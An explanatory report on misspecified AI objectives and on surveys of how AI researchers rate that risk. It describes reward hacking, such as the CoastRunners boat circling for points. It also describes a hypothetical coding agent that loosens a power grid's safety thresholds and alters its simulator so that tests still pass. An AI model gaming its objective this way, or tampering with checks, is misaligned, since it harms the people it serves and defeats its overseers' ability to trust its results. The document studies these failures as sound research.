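# How AI Researchers Perceive and Respond to Misspecified Objectives

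## What is a misspecified objective, and when does it become a safety risk?

A misspecified objective is a goal that can lead an artificial intelligence (AI) system to behave in ways its designers did not want. The problem arises because machine learning engineers rarely program behaviour step by step. They specify a measure for the system to optimise, then run an algorithm that adjusts the system until it scores well. They rely on a good score to indicate good behaviour. It usually does, more or less, but the algorithm improves the score even when it does not.

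Some researchers treat a misspecified objective as a routine engineering fault, while others see it as a possible route to catastrophe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that very capable systems with fixed goals would tend to cause disasters. They acknowledge that researchers disagree considerably about how likely people are to build an AI whose goals conflict with their own.

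### Objectives, proxies and gaming

A system's objective is whatever its training or instructions direct it to optimise. It can be a written goal or a loss function, which measures the error that training reduces. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the objective is a reward function, which scores the system's actions.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use a robot carrying a mug to show how an objective can be misspecified. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug to a new place within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is the cruder objective in the code, perhaps a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is how the robot behaves in a real kitchen, and that behaviour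 may be the first sign that the formula left something out.

The formula in the code is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. Proxies are common in machine learning, and many are good. Accuracy on a set of labelled pictures is a proxy for the ability to classify any picture, and skill at predicting the next word has turned out to be a powerful but imperfect proxy for giving sensible replies to text.

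A specification error is the mistake that creates a misspecified objective, though the mistake can be less careless than the word implies. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with commercial contracts, which routinely omit contingencies because nobody can foresee them all or afford to write them all down. Some misspecification is just bad drafting, but the rest would remain however careful the designer was, so the paper recommends that researchers design for a permanent gap between the reward and what people value. Whether researchers see this gap as a bug or as a permanent condition will affect how much it worries them.

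Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but defeats its purpose. Researchers call it reward hacking when the objective is a reward. Rudner and Toner mention a noughts-and-crosses program that evolved to win by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. They also mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handlers rewarded it with fish for bringing them litter. The dolphin stored litter in a corner and tore off small pieces to trade one at a time.

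### The boat race

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that the company trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect that aim, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

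OpenAI's boat-racing agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its average score was still 20 per cent higher than that of human players, so anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that it was an excellent racer.

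DeepMind (2020) attributes the CoastRunners failure to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps because it reaches the final goal too rarely to learn from it. These extra rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means, roughly, that each position has a fixed value and the agent receives only the difference in value when it moves. An agent that circles back to its start then gains nothing overall, whereas the targets in CoastRunners gave a reward on every lap.

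OpenAI called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a game, but drew a general warning from it. Designers often cannot capture exactly what they want, so they use proxies that are easy to measure. These proxies frequently work well, but sometimes lead to undesired or even dangerous actions.

### A household robot, and Russell's argument

In a hypothetical example, a robot has ten hours to divide between cleaning a house (c hours) and caring for an elderly resident (k hours), so c + k = 10. The reward function counts only cleaning, so the reward is c. The household values √(c × k), which means either activity is worthless without the other.

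| Cleaning (c) | Care (k) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Because k equals 10 − c, the true value is √(c(10 − c)), which peaks at 5 when c = 5. The reward, however, rises by one point with every extra hour of cleaning, so a robot that maximises it cleans for all ten hours, and the true value falls to 0. The robot neglects the resident even though neglect itself earns no reward, because care earns none either and takes time away from cleaning.

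Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, made the general argument in a short essay, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, he wrote, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for.

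Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this intuition into a theorem. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and the machine's objective includes only some of them. A resource constraint forces trade-offs, as the ten-hour day does for the robot. The machine can settle only in a state where every omitted attribute has fallen as low as it can go. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that its objective includes, and score higher.

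*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, questions whether Russell's claim is obviously true. According to the post, the claim probably holds when a system maximises or minimises a variable and so drives it to unusual values, but things may differ when the variable need only reach some plausible level. A robot that earned full reward for five hours of cleaning and nothing more for a sixth would have no reason to take the last five hours away from the resident, but also no reason to spend them on care.

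Russell has since widened the argument into a criticism of how the field works. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he called its standard approach increasingly untenable in real applications because objectives are so hard to specify completely and correctly. He proposed machines that remain uncertain about the true objective and therefore defer more to people.

### When does the gap do harm?

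A designer can leave something out of an objective without losing anything. Suppose the resident is in good health and the household's true value is c + k/10, so that an hour of care is worth a tenth of an hour of cleaning. The reward still omits care and the robot still cleans for ten hours, but the household now gets a value of 10, the highest possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise concede that the state their theorem describes "may not even be suboptimal".

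They also work out when the loss is certain. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, which tends to be true when each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the last. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to hurt. Under those conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's wellbeing below any given level, whichever algorithm is used. The robot example is milder because its formula stops at zero, while a real patient who goes without care for long enough can end up much worse off than that.

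The risk from a misspecified objective depends on the task, including how soon someone would notice an error. In 2021, Rudner and Toner thought specification problems were unlikely to do major harm while machine learning was limited to narrow uses such as recommending products or detecting card fraud, where operators would often catch errors quickly. They worried more about errors that testing does not reveal. Amazon trained a résumé-rating tool on the résumés of people it had already hired, and engineers took several months to discover that the tool marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

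The risk also depends on which actions the system can take. The CoastRunners agent could only steer a boat in a game. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect misspecified or misinterpreted instructions to have more potential to cause accidents as assistants gain autonomy to plan and carry out sequences of actions. Restricting actions can help even when the objective stays wrong. If a rule reserves four of the robot's hours for care, the robot cleans for six, and the true value is √24, about 4.9, which is almost the optimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly prove that if the machine leaves every omitted attribute untouched, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when true value rises. But someone must then protect many attributes that nobody has managed to list.

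The harm also depends on how strongly the system optimises. Suppose the robot starts with two hours of cleaning, which gives a true value of 4. An algorithm that improves the reward a little, to c = 5, raises the true value to 5. If it keeps going, the true value eventually falls below where it started. At c = 8, more cleaning adds true value at a rate of 0.25 per hour, while the lost care subtracts it at a rate of 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a model of a content recommender that optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits diversity and community well-being. They also find that people can stay ahead of the decline by revising the proxy at regular intervals, provided the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react.

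Marklund and colleagues consider the limiting case of an extremely capable agent. In their example, a coding agent runs the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to manage either. Engineers could patch this failure once they had seen it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

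The paper's central theorem sets a minimum on the information that an objective must contain about the designer's real preferences if a highly capable agent is to optimise it safely. The minimum is a product:

information needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is a capable agent's average chance of bringing about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome where that chance is highest. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer among all possible ones. In a complicated world, any exact outcome is very hard to bring about, so p is tiny and the requirement is enormous. A more encouraging theorem shows that, under a mild condition, some proxy containing little information always improves on the starting point, as long as the agent optimises it only weakly.

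Both papers prove results about mathematical models. The basic version of the bound assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, and an extension only partly relaxes this assumption. The results also concern a machine that fully maximizes one fixed objective. How closely any actual system resembles that machine is an empirical question, so two people can accept the proofs and still disagree about the danger.

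### Failures with other causes

A system can behave badly even when its objective is correct. Suppose the designer gets the reward right, √(c × k), but trains the robot only in homes where the resident always sits in the kitchen. The robot might learn to go to the kitchen rather than to the resident, and nobody could tell the difference until the resident sat somewhere else. Here the system has failed to learn a correct objective. One way to distinguish this from a specification error is to score the bad behaviour with the reward function as written. Neglecting the resident gets the maximum score under the faulty reward and zero under the correct one.

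Misuse is a different problem because the system does what its user wants, as when a thief persuades the robot to unlock the front door. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists poorly specified objectives, unexpected generalisation and harmful human use as separate sources of danger. A researcher may therefore worry a good deal about AI because of misuse but little about misspecified objectives. The paper adds that research on specification errors can show that a type of failure exists without establishing any probability of human extinction. Each further step, from local failure to spreading damage to the collapse of every safeguard, needs its own evidence.

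### Knowing, judging and acting

Studies of AI researchers measure several things that are easy to confuse. A researcher knows about the problem if she can recognise or describe a case in which the objective differs from what its designers intended. She judges it dangerous if she thinks the specification risk, the chance that such an error leads to harm, is serious. She acts on that judgement if it changes what she tests, which methods she chooses, or what she refuses to release.

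It is easy to see why someone who knows a lot about misspecified objectives might not be alarmed by them. Marklund and colleagues, who are alarmed themselves, report that most of the reward hacking in earlier literature was benign and that designers can typically fix it by changing the objective. An engineer who has fixed a dozen reward functions has some reason to expect to fix the next one. People without much practical knowledge can also be alarmed, since Russell's argument takes a paragraph to state and a reader can find it convincing without having written a reward function.

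A worried researcher may still do nothing, because the danger seems distant, because her job is something else, or because no remedy looks good enough. Rudner and Toner found the existing methods hard to implement or too costly for many applications, and none came with a guarantee. Researchers who act without being worried are probably just as common. OpenAI's suggested remedies for the boat race included learning from human demonstrations and feedback, and people have ordinary reasons to work on both even if they aren't worried. In one early experiment, researchers used hundreds of human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write as a formula.

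Judgement is the easiest of the three to ask about. Survey designers have summarised Russell's argument in a few lines of a questionnaire and asked researchers how important they think the problem is.

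## How many researchers call the problem important when a survey asks them directly?

In an October 2023 survey, 54 per cent of the machine learning researchers who assessed Russell's argument said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the result in October 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, together with results from a smaller 2022 survey. But on the whole, the same researchers did not rate work on the problem as more valuable today than work on other problems in AI.

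Both surveys are part of a series started in 2016 by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, with links to the AI safety community. A fourth round went out in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026.

### Who answered

AI Impacts selects people by what they have published. Its first two rounds went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of those who had published there the previous year, because another survey team had the other half. It received 738 replies, a response rate of 17 per cent.

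For 2023 the team added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and tried to reach everyone who had published in any of the six venues in 2022. It collected about 21,800 names and found e-mail addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. From those it got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. The 2016 rate was somewhat higher, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

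The apparent change of opinion does not seem to come from a change in who was invited. NeurIPS and ICML authors made up 58 per cent of the 2023 respondents, and their answers closely resembled those of the full sample.

The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team offered each participant $50, after a trial in which people who expected payment replied much more often than people who did not. To see who was underrepresented, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61 per cent as common among those who replied as among those who did not, so the results lean towards the views of academics. Critics have raised other objections, mostly about whether worried researchers are more likely to respond.

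To keep the questionnaire short, the software gave each of the 2,778 respondents a random selection of questions. AI Impacts says that between 5 and 50 per cent of respondents saw any given question, for most questions. A small number of answers to a question therefore doesn't mean that people refused to answer it. On average, 96 per cent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

Random selection keeps the smaller group representative of all the respondents, but having fewer people makes the percentages less precise. With half of the 2023 sample, about 1,390 people, the 54 per cent would have a margin of error of roughly 2.6 percentage points. With 5 per cent of the sample, about 140 people, the margin would be roughly 8 points, so the true share could be below half.

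### The three questions on Russell's argument

Participants first read a summary of the argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then answered three questions, each with five options.

| Question | Range of answers | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" | From "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field" | 13% chose the top answer and 41% "very important"; the other 46% chose "moderately important" or lower |
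| "How valuable is it to work on this problem today", relative to other AI problems? | From "much less valuable" to "much more valuable" | Most did not rate it above other problems |
| "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?" | From "much easier" to "much harder" | 21% said "much harder" and 36% "harder"; the other 43% said "as hard" or easier |

The paper's main text gives no percentages for the lower answers or for any answer to the question about value. The 46 per cent who rated the problem below "very important" include an unstated number who thought it moderately important, so counting them all as sceptics would be a mistake.

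The 54 per cent figure also doesn't show how many researchers are alarmed, because respondents didn't have to say how likely or how bad the harm was. Someone who regards faulty reward functions as an expensive nuisance could honestly tick "very important". Respondents had also just read the argument, some of them perhaps for the first time, so the result measures how researchers judge the problem after reading an explanation of it.

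Another question in the same survey suggests that many respondents would not want their answer read as support for public alarm. Asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 44 per cent of 671 respondents said "to a large extent" and 11 per cent said "almost entirely". Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the general public. Russell could have found a real problem even if most people who worry about AI are confused, and at least some researchers probably believe both.

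AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the rounds are fairly easy to compare. Researchers in 2022 rated the problem as more important, harder and more valuable to work on than researchers had in 2016. The answers in 2023 followed the same pattern as those of 2022.

The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, before the launch of ChatGPT and the widely publicised 2023 open letters on AI risk, so those events cannot explain the rise between 2016 and 2022. They may have affected the 2023 answers, but any effect was too small to change the overall pattern.

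### Why an important problem may not be worth working on now

None of the three questions asks people for their reasons, so any explanation of the gap between importance and value is partly guesswork.

Some of the difference between the two answers may come from the wording of the questions. A researcher can call a problem very important without comparing it with anything, but the question about value requires a comparison. If she thinks privacy and reliability are very important too, she can consistently say that work on Russell's problem is about as valuable as other work.

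Difficulty could also explain why the two answers differ. Suppose that solving the specification problem would bring 100 units of benefit, and that a year of work today has a 1 per cent chance of solving it, so the expected benefit is 1 unit. Suppose also that making medical image classifiers reliable would bring only 20 units, but a year of work has a 10 per cent chance of success, so the expected benefit is 2 units. A researcher with these beliefs would call the specification problem five times as important but work on the classifiers. The 57 per cent who thought Russell's problem harder than others may have reasoned this way, though difficulty can also be a reason to start early, since a problem that needs thirty years of work must be started at least thirty years before the solution is needed.

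The problem may also seem distant, because the argument concerns highly advanced AI. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Anyone who expected to wait that long might reasonably have doubted that methods developed on 2023 systems would still apply.

The surveys give some reason to doubt this last explanation, that researchers were simply waiting for advanced AI to get nearer. If distance in time were the main thing holding the value ratings down, the ratings should have changed more when the forecast date moved more. Between 2016 and 2022 the date barely moved, from 2061 to 2060, yet researchers came to see work on the problem as more valuable. Between 2022 and 2023 the date moved 13 years closer, but the answers to Russell's questions kept the same pattern. The test is weak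 because it compares averages across different groups of people, and a description of the overall pattern would not show a small shift.

### How wrong goals rank among other worries

In another part of the 2023 survey, 1,345 participants rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, choosing from no concern, a little, substantial concern or extreme concern. Two of the scenarios were about AI systems with the wrong goals. In one, a powerful system "has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe". In the other, systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in making decisions.

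The paper's chart ranks eleven scenarios by level of concern, with the catastrophe caused by badly set goals seventh and the scenario in which humans lose their part in decisions tenth. Only the scenario in which people struggle to find meaning once machines do nearly all the work ranks lower. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranks first, with 86 per cent of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The manipulation of public opinion follows at 79 per cent. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations, are both at 73 per cent, and worsening economic inequality is at 71 per cent. For every scenario, more than 30 per cent of respondents thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted.

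Grace and colleagues point out that their data cannot show whether respondents found a scenario worrying because it would be disastrous or because it is likely. Deepfakes already existed in 2023, so a respondent might have put them first because she was sure they would spread, while believing that a catastrophe from badly set goals would be far worse if it happened.

The list also hides some specification risk by placing it under other headings. Sixth place went to biased AI making unjust situations worse, and respondents were given the example of a system that learns to discriminate by gender or race in hiring. Amazon's résumé tool did roughly that because it relied on a poor proxy. A recommender system that manipulates opinion while optimizing for clicks also has a misspecified objective, but respondents would have counted it under manipulation. The low rank of the two "wrong goals" scenarios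 shows that researchers worried less about powerful systems running out of control than about other things on the list, but it doesn't show that they worried little about bad objectives.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer study, puts some of the same worries near the top. In late 2025, 272 international experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. None of these is explicitly a misspecified objective, although a system with dangerous capabilities can do more damage if its objective is misspecified. A direct comparison with the AI Impacts list would be unreliable because the experts were looking five years ahead instead of thirty, and the study was designed to rank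 risks for people who have to manage them.

### The survey of December 2024

Searches did not find AI Impacts' own report on its fourth survey, so these figures come from the press. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the most detail. The survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

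Portfolio gives no figures for the three questions on Russell's argument, so it is unclear whether the 54 per cent figure has changed since 2023. It does report on the scenarios, which ranked in nearly the same order as before. False information again came first, at 83 per cent, followed by large-scale manipulation of opinion at 77 per cent. The scenarios about dangerous groups, authoritarian control and inequality ranged from 69 to 72 per cent. The two about wrong goals were more than 20 points lower, at 46 and 43 per cent, though Portfolio describes them too loosely to tell which figure belongs to which.

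The estimated chance of the worst outcomes rose more. The median 2024 respondent put the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was about 18 per cent. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives the same median and mean. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers in total, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent at 25 per cent or more.

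Fear of misuse alone could account for a high estimate, so none of these answers isolates specification risk. One version of the question comes closer because it covers only extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. In 2023, 51 per cent of the 661 people who received that version answered 10 per cent or more. Among the 1,321 people who received the version covering any cause, 47 per cent did.

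Extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction through AI of any kind, since the first is one form of the second. The two versions went to different people, so a gap of four points could be chance, or naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to picture. Either way, these percentages are too sensitive to wording to rely on heavily. People can also lose control of a system for reasons other than a mistake in its objective, such as a security failure.

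The 2023 survey also asked about 650 respondents how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was "even chance" or higher for every trait except taking actions to gain power. That trait is central to one prominent argument for extinction-level danger, which holds that a system might seek power because power helps with almost any goal, including a badly written one. A researcher who doubts that step can accept Russell's point about objectives and still not expect disaster. Grace and colleagues do not report how each person's answers on power-seeking matched their answers on Russell's argument, so the survey cannot show how many reason this way.

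### Wanting more AI safety research

The most popular position in these surveys, that AI safety should have more priority, is also the least specific. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, including some who had taken part in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the questionnaire, and 68 per cent of these respondents said that AI safety should have more priority than it did at the time.

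Zhang and colleagues told respondents that AI safety meant making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at behaving "in accordance with the operator's intentions". Only the last of these is close to specification, and even that covers more than mistakes in an objective. A researcher might say that safety needs more priority because she wants more work on image classifiers that fail in fog. The objective may be fine, since it rewards correct labels, and the fault may lie in training data with too few foggy pictures. A colleague might give the same answer only because he worries that attackers could trick the classifier with stickers on road signs. The survey would still have found 68 per cent if all of them had reasons like these and none were concerned about misspecified objectives.

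AI Impacts uses a different but no narrower definition, which counts any AI research whose main aim is to minimise risks rather than improve capabilities. In 2023, half of the respondents saw an extra example about bias in AI systems, but this made no difference to the results.

| Survey | Number of answers | Wanted more priority for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | at most 524 | 68% |
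| AI Impacts, 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |
| AI Impacts, 2024, as reported by Portfolio | at most 1,580 | 72% |

Zhang and colleagues, who give the 2016 figure as 47 per cent, warned that their new definition of safety might explain some of the increase by 2019. But the later AI Impacts surveys kept the 2016 question and found nearly as large a rise by 2022, so opinion had probably changed, whatever each respondent took safety to mean.

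More safety research is also easy to favour because the question includes no trade-off. When AI Impacts asked about the pace of AI progress, where the trade-off is more obvious, respondents were divided. In 2023, 35 per cent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39 per cent said faster progress would. In 2024, according to Portfolio, each side had 34 per cent, although support for "much slower" progress had grown from 5 to 9 per cent.

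In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked AI researchers to rate, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage each of several issues carefully over the next ten years. One issue was value alignment, defined as AI systems being "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". Researchers rated it significantly less important than the American public had in a survey the year before, though they rated preventing failures of critical AI systems slightly more important than the public did. Value alignment was not among the researchers' five highest-rated issues, which included bias in criminal justice and the safety of autonomous vehicles. However, someone who works on self-driving cars might regard a badly chosen objective as part of vehicle safety, and would have had no reason to record that worry under alignment.

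## How many researchers know the problem or raise it unprompted?

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Of the 3,718 who answered, 4.0 per cent wrote about keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control, and 3.4 per cent wrote about existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. The most common worry was malicious use by people, at 10.6 per cent. Eight months earlier, AI Impacts had asked researchers about Russell's argument, and 54 per cent of them called the problem at least very important.

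Both results can be right, because the UCL figures count a worry only if it outranks all others. Neither result shows how many researchers had already come across the problem. The best available figure is from a small survey published in 2025, in which a third of AI experts had either never heard of the alignment problem or knew only its name.

### The UCL survey and its open question

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) drew their sample for *What are AI researchers worried about?* from a large online preprint repository. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had written papers in four AI categories since January 2020, and e-mailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The list included scientists from other fields who use AI, and social scientists who study it. The team offered no payment.

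Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the questionnaire, and the team used this number to calculate its response rate of 7.6 per cent. Of these, 5,318 finished. The team analysed answers from 4,260 respondents, about 4.3 per cent of the people it had invited. More than three-quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Its wording suggested no particular answer, but the questionnaire also contained a list of risks, which could have influenced people's answers if they saw it first.

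The team tried topic-modelling software without success, then sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories, or codes. The team cut these to 51, including one for answers that did not address the question, and then coded the rest. An answer could receive up to three codes, so the shares add up to about 137 per cent. An answer that mentioned both unemployment and alignment, for example, would count under both.

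| Category | Share of answers | What the team put in it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes from AI systems |
| Performance | 4.0% | False output and other limits in accuracy and robustness |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values or under control |
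| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

O'Donovan and colleagues round the figure for existential risk to 3 per cent and present it as a corrective to the attention that the media and policymakers give such risks. Karanam, who did most of the coding, is a little more cautious. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she says that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the alignment or control of future systems. She also acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

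The last five rows of the table add up to 12.0 per cent. That total is an upper limit, since the same answer may appear in more than one row, and it includes some very loose matches. The paper's example for "advanced AI" is a respondent who wrote, "I think the most interesting one is AGI."

### Why a small share can hide wide recognition

If every researcher in a department thought misspecified objectives were a serious danger but worried slightly more about privacy, their answers to the UCL question would show no concern about objectives.

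With 51 categories, no worry was likely to get a large share. The average category got about 2.7 per cent, so alignment and control, which tied for ninth place, did better than most. Allowing more choices raises every share. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, each of the 272 experts could choose three top concerns from a list of 24. The average risk would get 12.5 per cent if every expert used all three choices. Even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 per cent.

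That study also gives a reason not to equate experts' top concerns with the most dangerous risks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth for severity. Everyone chose top concerns, whereas only specialists rated each risk's severity, and the study suggests that some risks may be more salient to people who do not specialise in them.

The UCL survey offers the best evidence of how a list of options affects answers, because the same people answered both an open question and one with a list. Tech Brew (2025), a technology news site, reports that 77 per cent of respondents ticked misinformation and fake news on the list of possible harms. In the open question, the figure for misinformation was 8.8 per cent. On the list, 65 per cent ticked the use of personal data without consent, while the figure for privacy in the open question was 4.0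 per cent, the same as for alignment and control.

Offering a list therefore multiplied the share of respondents naming one worry by about nine, and the share naming a roughly similar one by sixteen. If the share for alignment and control grew by the same factors, between 35 and 65 per cent of respondents would tick it. There is no particular reason to expect the same factors to apply, and people know far more about fake news than about reward functions. But the calculation shows that 4.0 per cent raising the problem in an open question is compatible with half the field recognising it.

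Prompting probably affects answers in several ways. A list lets people tick as many items as they like, and it reminds them of worries they hold but had not thought of at the time. AI Impacts went further and explained Russell's argument before asking about it.

The two surveys covered different people at different times, which may also explain part of the gap. Answers varied with expectations about AI, for example. In the UCL survey, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, although the questionnaire did not define the term. Of those who agreed, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment and 2 per cent named hype, compared with 1 per cent and 10 per cent of those who disagreed.

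UCL's data are also more than two years old. A newer poll shows a similar contrast, though its small sample makes it weaker evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. Most of them still saw the main dangers in how people use AI and in its effects on society. Yet when asked about self-improving AI systems, 64 per cent found it very or somewhat plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

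### Specification errors under other names

The UCL categories mostly describe harms rather than causes such as specification errors, so a researcher who worries about the effects of a bad objective may never mention the objective itself.

Such answers are likely to appear under "Performance". The team's example there comes from a respondent who worried that AI "can very confidently convey wrong information". Developers often train language models to produce replies that people rate highly. If the raters prefer confident replies, a model can improve its score by sounding confident, and then the falsehood comes from a poor proxy. But a model may also be wrong because its training data lacked the relevant facts, in which case a better objective might not help. It is unclear from the answer which of these the respondent had in mind, and perhaps it was neither.

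Some answers about bias are ambiguous in the same way. One respondent feared that systems would find patterns in biased historical data and spread discrimination, much as Amazon's résumé tool did.

A search for the words "goals" and "align" would also have wrongly counted two respondents as worried about misspecification. One complained that AI "focuses on the wrong goals", but meant that it helped with intellectual tasks when it should have been doing the laundry. The team sensibly filed this answer under profit-driven development. The other wrote that the objectives of big technology companies do not align with human well-being. Both were criticising what companies choose to build.

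These categories don't show how many researchers had specification errors in mind. Even "alignment and control" is too broad, since it can include losses of control that have nothing to do with the objective. The largest category includes at least one clear rejection of the whole idea, from a researcher who was not worried about "super intelligent gone-rogue AI" but feared what people would do with much less intelligent systems. However, Karanam notes that few people who mentioned misuse gave details, so it is hard to tell how many would agree.

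### How many know the terms?

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked more directly, surveying 111 people on whether they had heard of the problem. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) All of them had studied machine learning at graduate level or worked with it for at least a year. Field e-mailed 1,090 people and estimates a response rate of about 10 per cent. Most of the recipients had written NeurIPS papers. The others were about 100 PhD students, some 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded his work.

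Field asked participants how well they knew each of eight terms, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The options were "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well".

| AI safety term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew a fair amount, or knew it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
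| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

With so few respondents, the first two percentages in the third column each have a margin of error of about nine points, even if the sample has no other flaws.

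Field writes in his abstract, and again in his discussion, that only 21 per cent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. His detailed results show that this is a slip. The 21 per cent knew a fair amount about the idea or knew it well, and another 16 per cent knew a little. The other 63 per cent include an unreported number who had heard of the term but knew nothing more. At least 37 per cent had therefore heard of it, and the true share is probably a good deal higher.

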